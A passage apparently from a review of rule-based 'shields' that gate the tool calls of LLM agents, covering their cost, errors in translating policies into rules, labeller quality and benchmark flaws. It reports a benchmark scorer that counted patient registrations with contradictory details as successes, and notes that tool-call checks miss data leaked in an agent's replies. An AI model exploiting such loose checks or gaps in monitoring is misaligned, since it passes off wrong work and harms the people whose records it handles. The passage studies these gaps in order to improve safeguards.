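MENTOR's labelling fee does not include the extra calls the agent makes when it runs with a shield. On the operations tasks, Qwen3 made 4.3 calls per task without a shield, 5.3 with the prompt shield and 8.3 with the token shield. Each call took around ten seconds, so a task took roughly 43 seconds without a shield, 51 with the prompt shield and 87 with the token shield.

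### Errors in translation

*NOMOS* (2026), which compiles policies into automatic gates, warns that a layer without judgement will enforce any errors introduced in translating the policy into rules. Handwritten rules can contain such errors too. When Reddy and colleagues audited their gates, they found that the cancellation gate was right in all 161 of its refusals, but the baggage gate was right in only two of 42. Task success rose when they removed the baggage gate.

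A shield can also fail because its designers left rules out. In *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code*, Mondl, Maisel and Brock (2026) studied an 88-rule policy for agents that handle medical records, of which earlier researchers had hand-coded 23 rules. They used a model to translate the policy into code, and a syntax checker and two further model calls to find faults in each version. They then replayed 300 runs in which the hand-coded guards had left no violations of the 23 rules. The model-written rules would have blocked 167 of those runs, including 85 of the 86 that tried to change a record.

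This could mean that the wider rules caught many real violations or were too strict. A rule that blocked every change would have scored 86 out of 86, and the study didn't test whether agents could still finish their work. The two rules that fired most often require the agent to restate the patient's details and get confirmation before a change. Mondl and colleagues also note that the code is stateless, which limits rules about the order of steps. They add that developers tend to switch off protection that interferes too often.

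MENTOR tests its translation of the manual before using it. One model translates the manual into rules, while another invents example runs and labels them as compliant or not. A program finds the runs on which the rules and labels disagree, and the models revise one or the other. Agreement is evidence that the translation is right but doesn't prove it, since both models may misread the same sentence. The choice of translator matters a great deal. Qwen3 succeeded in all three runs on 64% of the operations tasks with Claude Opus 5's rules, but on 34% with rules from two other models. Kamath and colleagues had an easier case, the retail tasks, where rules written by Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave the same results as their handwritten ones.

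A poor labeller can lower an agent's success rate more than a poor translator can. Qwen3 completed 80% of the patient tasks in all three runs when GPT-4.1 supplied the labels. The rate fell to between 2% and 7%, far worse than with no shield, when the labels came from open models that had not been trained for labelling. A 4-billion-parameter model that Anand and colleagues trained on GPT-4.1's labels brought it back up to 68%.

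Good feedback can reduce the harm from a faulty rule. *Sapien* (2026) returns the argument that failed and the code of the check that rejected it. If a faulty rule blocks one legitimate way of doing a task but permits another, the agent may be able to use this information to find the permitted one.

The benchmarks have translation errors too. On SOP-Bench, which includes the task of registering hospital patients, the scoring program ignores the arguments of tool calls. Anand and colleagues found that in 68% of the unshielded Qwen3 runs it counted as successes, the agent had registered a patient with details that contradicted its own lookups. They left the benchmark out of their main results.

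MENTOR also checks only tool calls, not the agent's messages to people. If the phone company's assistant is allowed to open the sister's record for a legitimate reason, its reply could contain her address even though every tool call complied.
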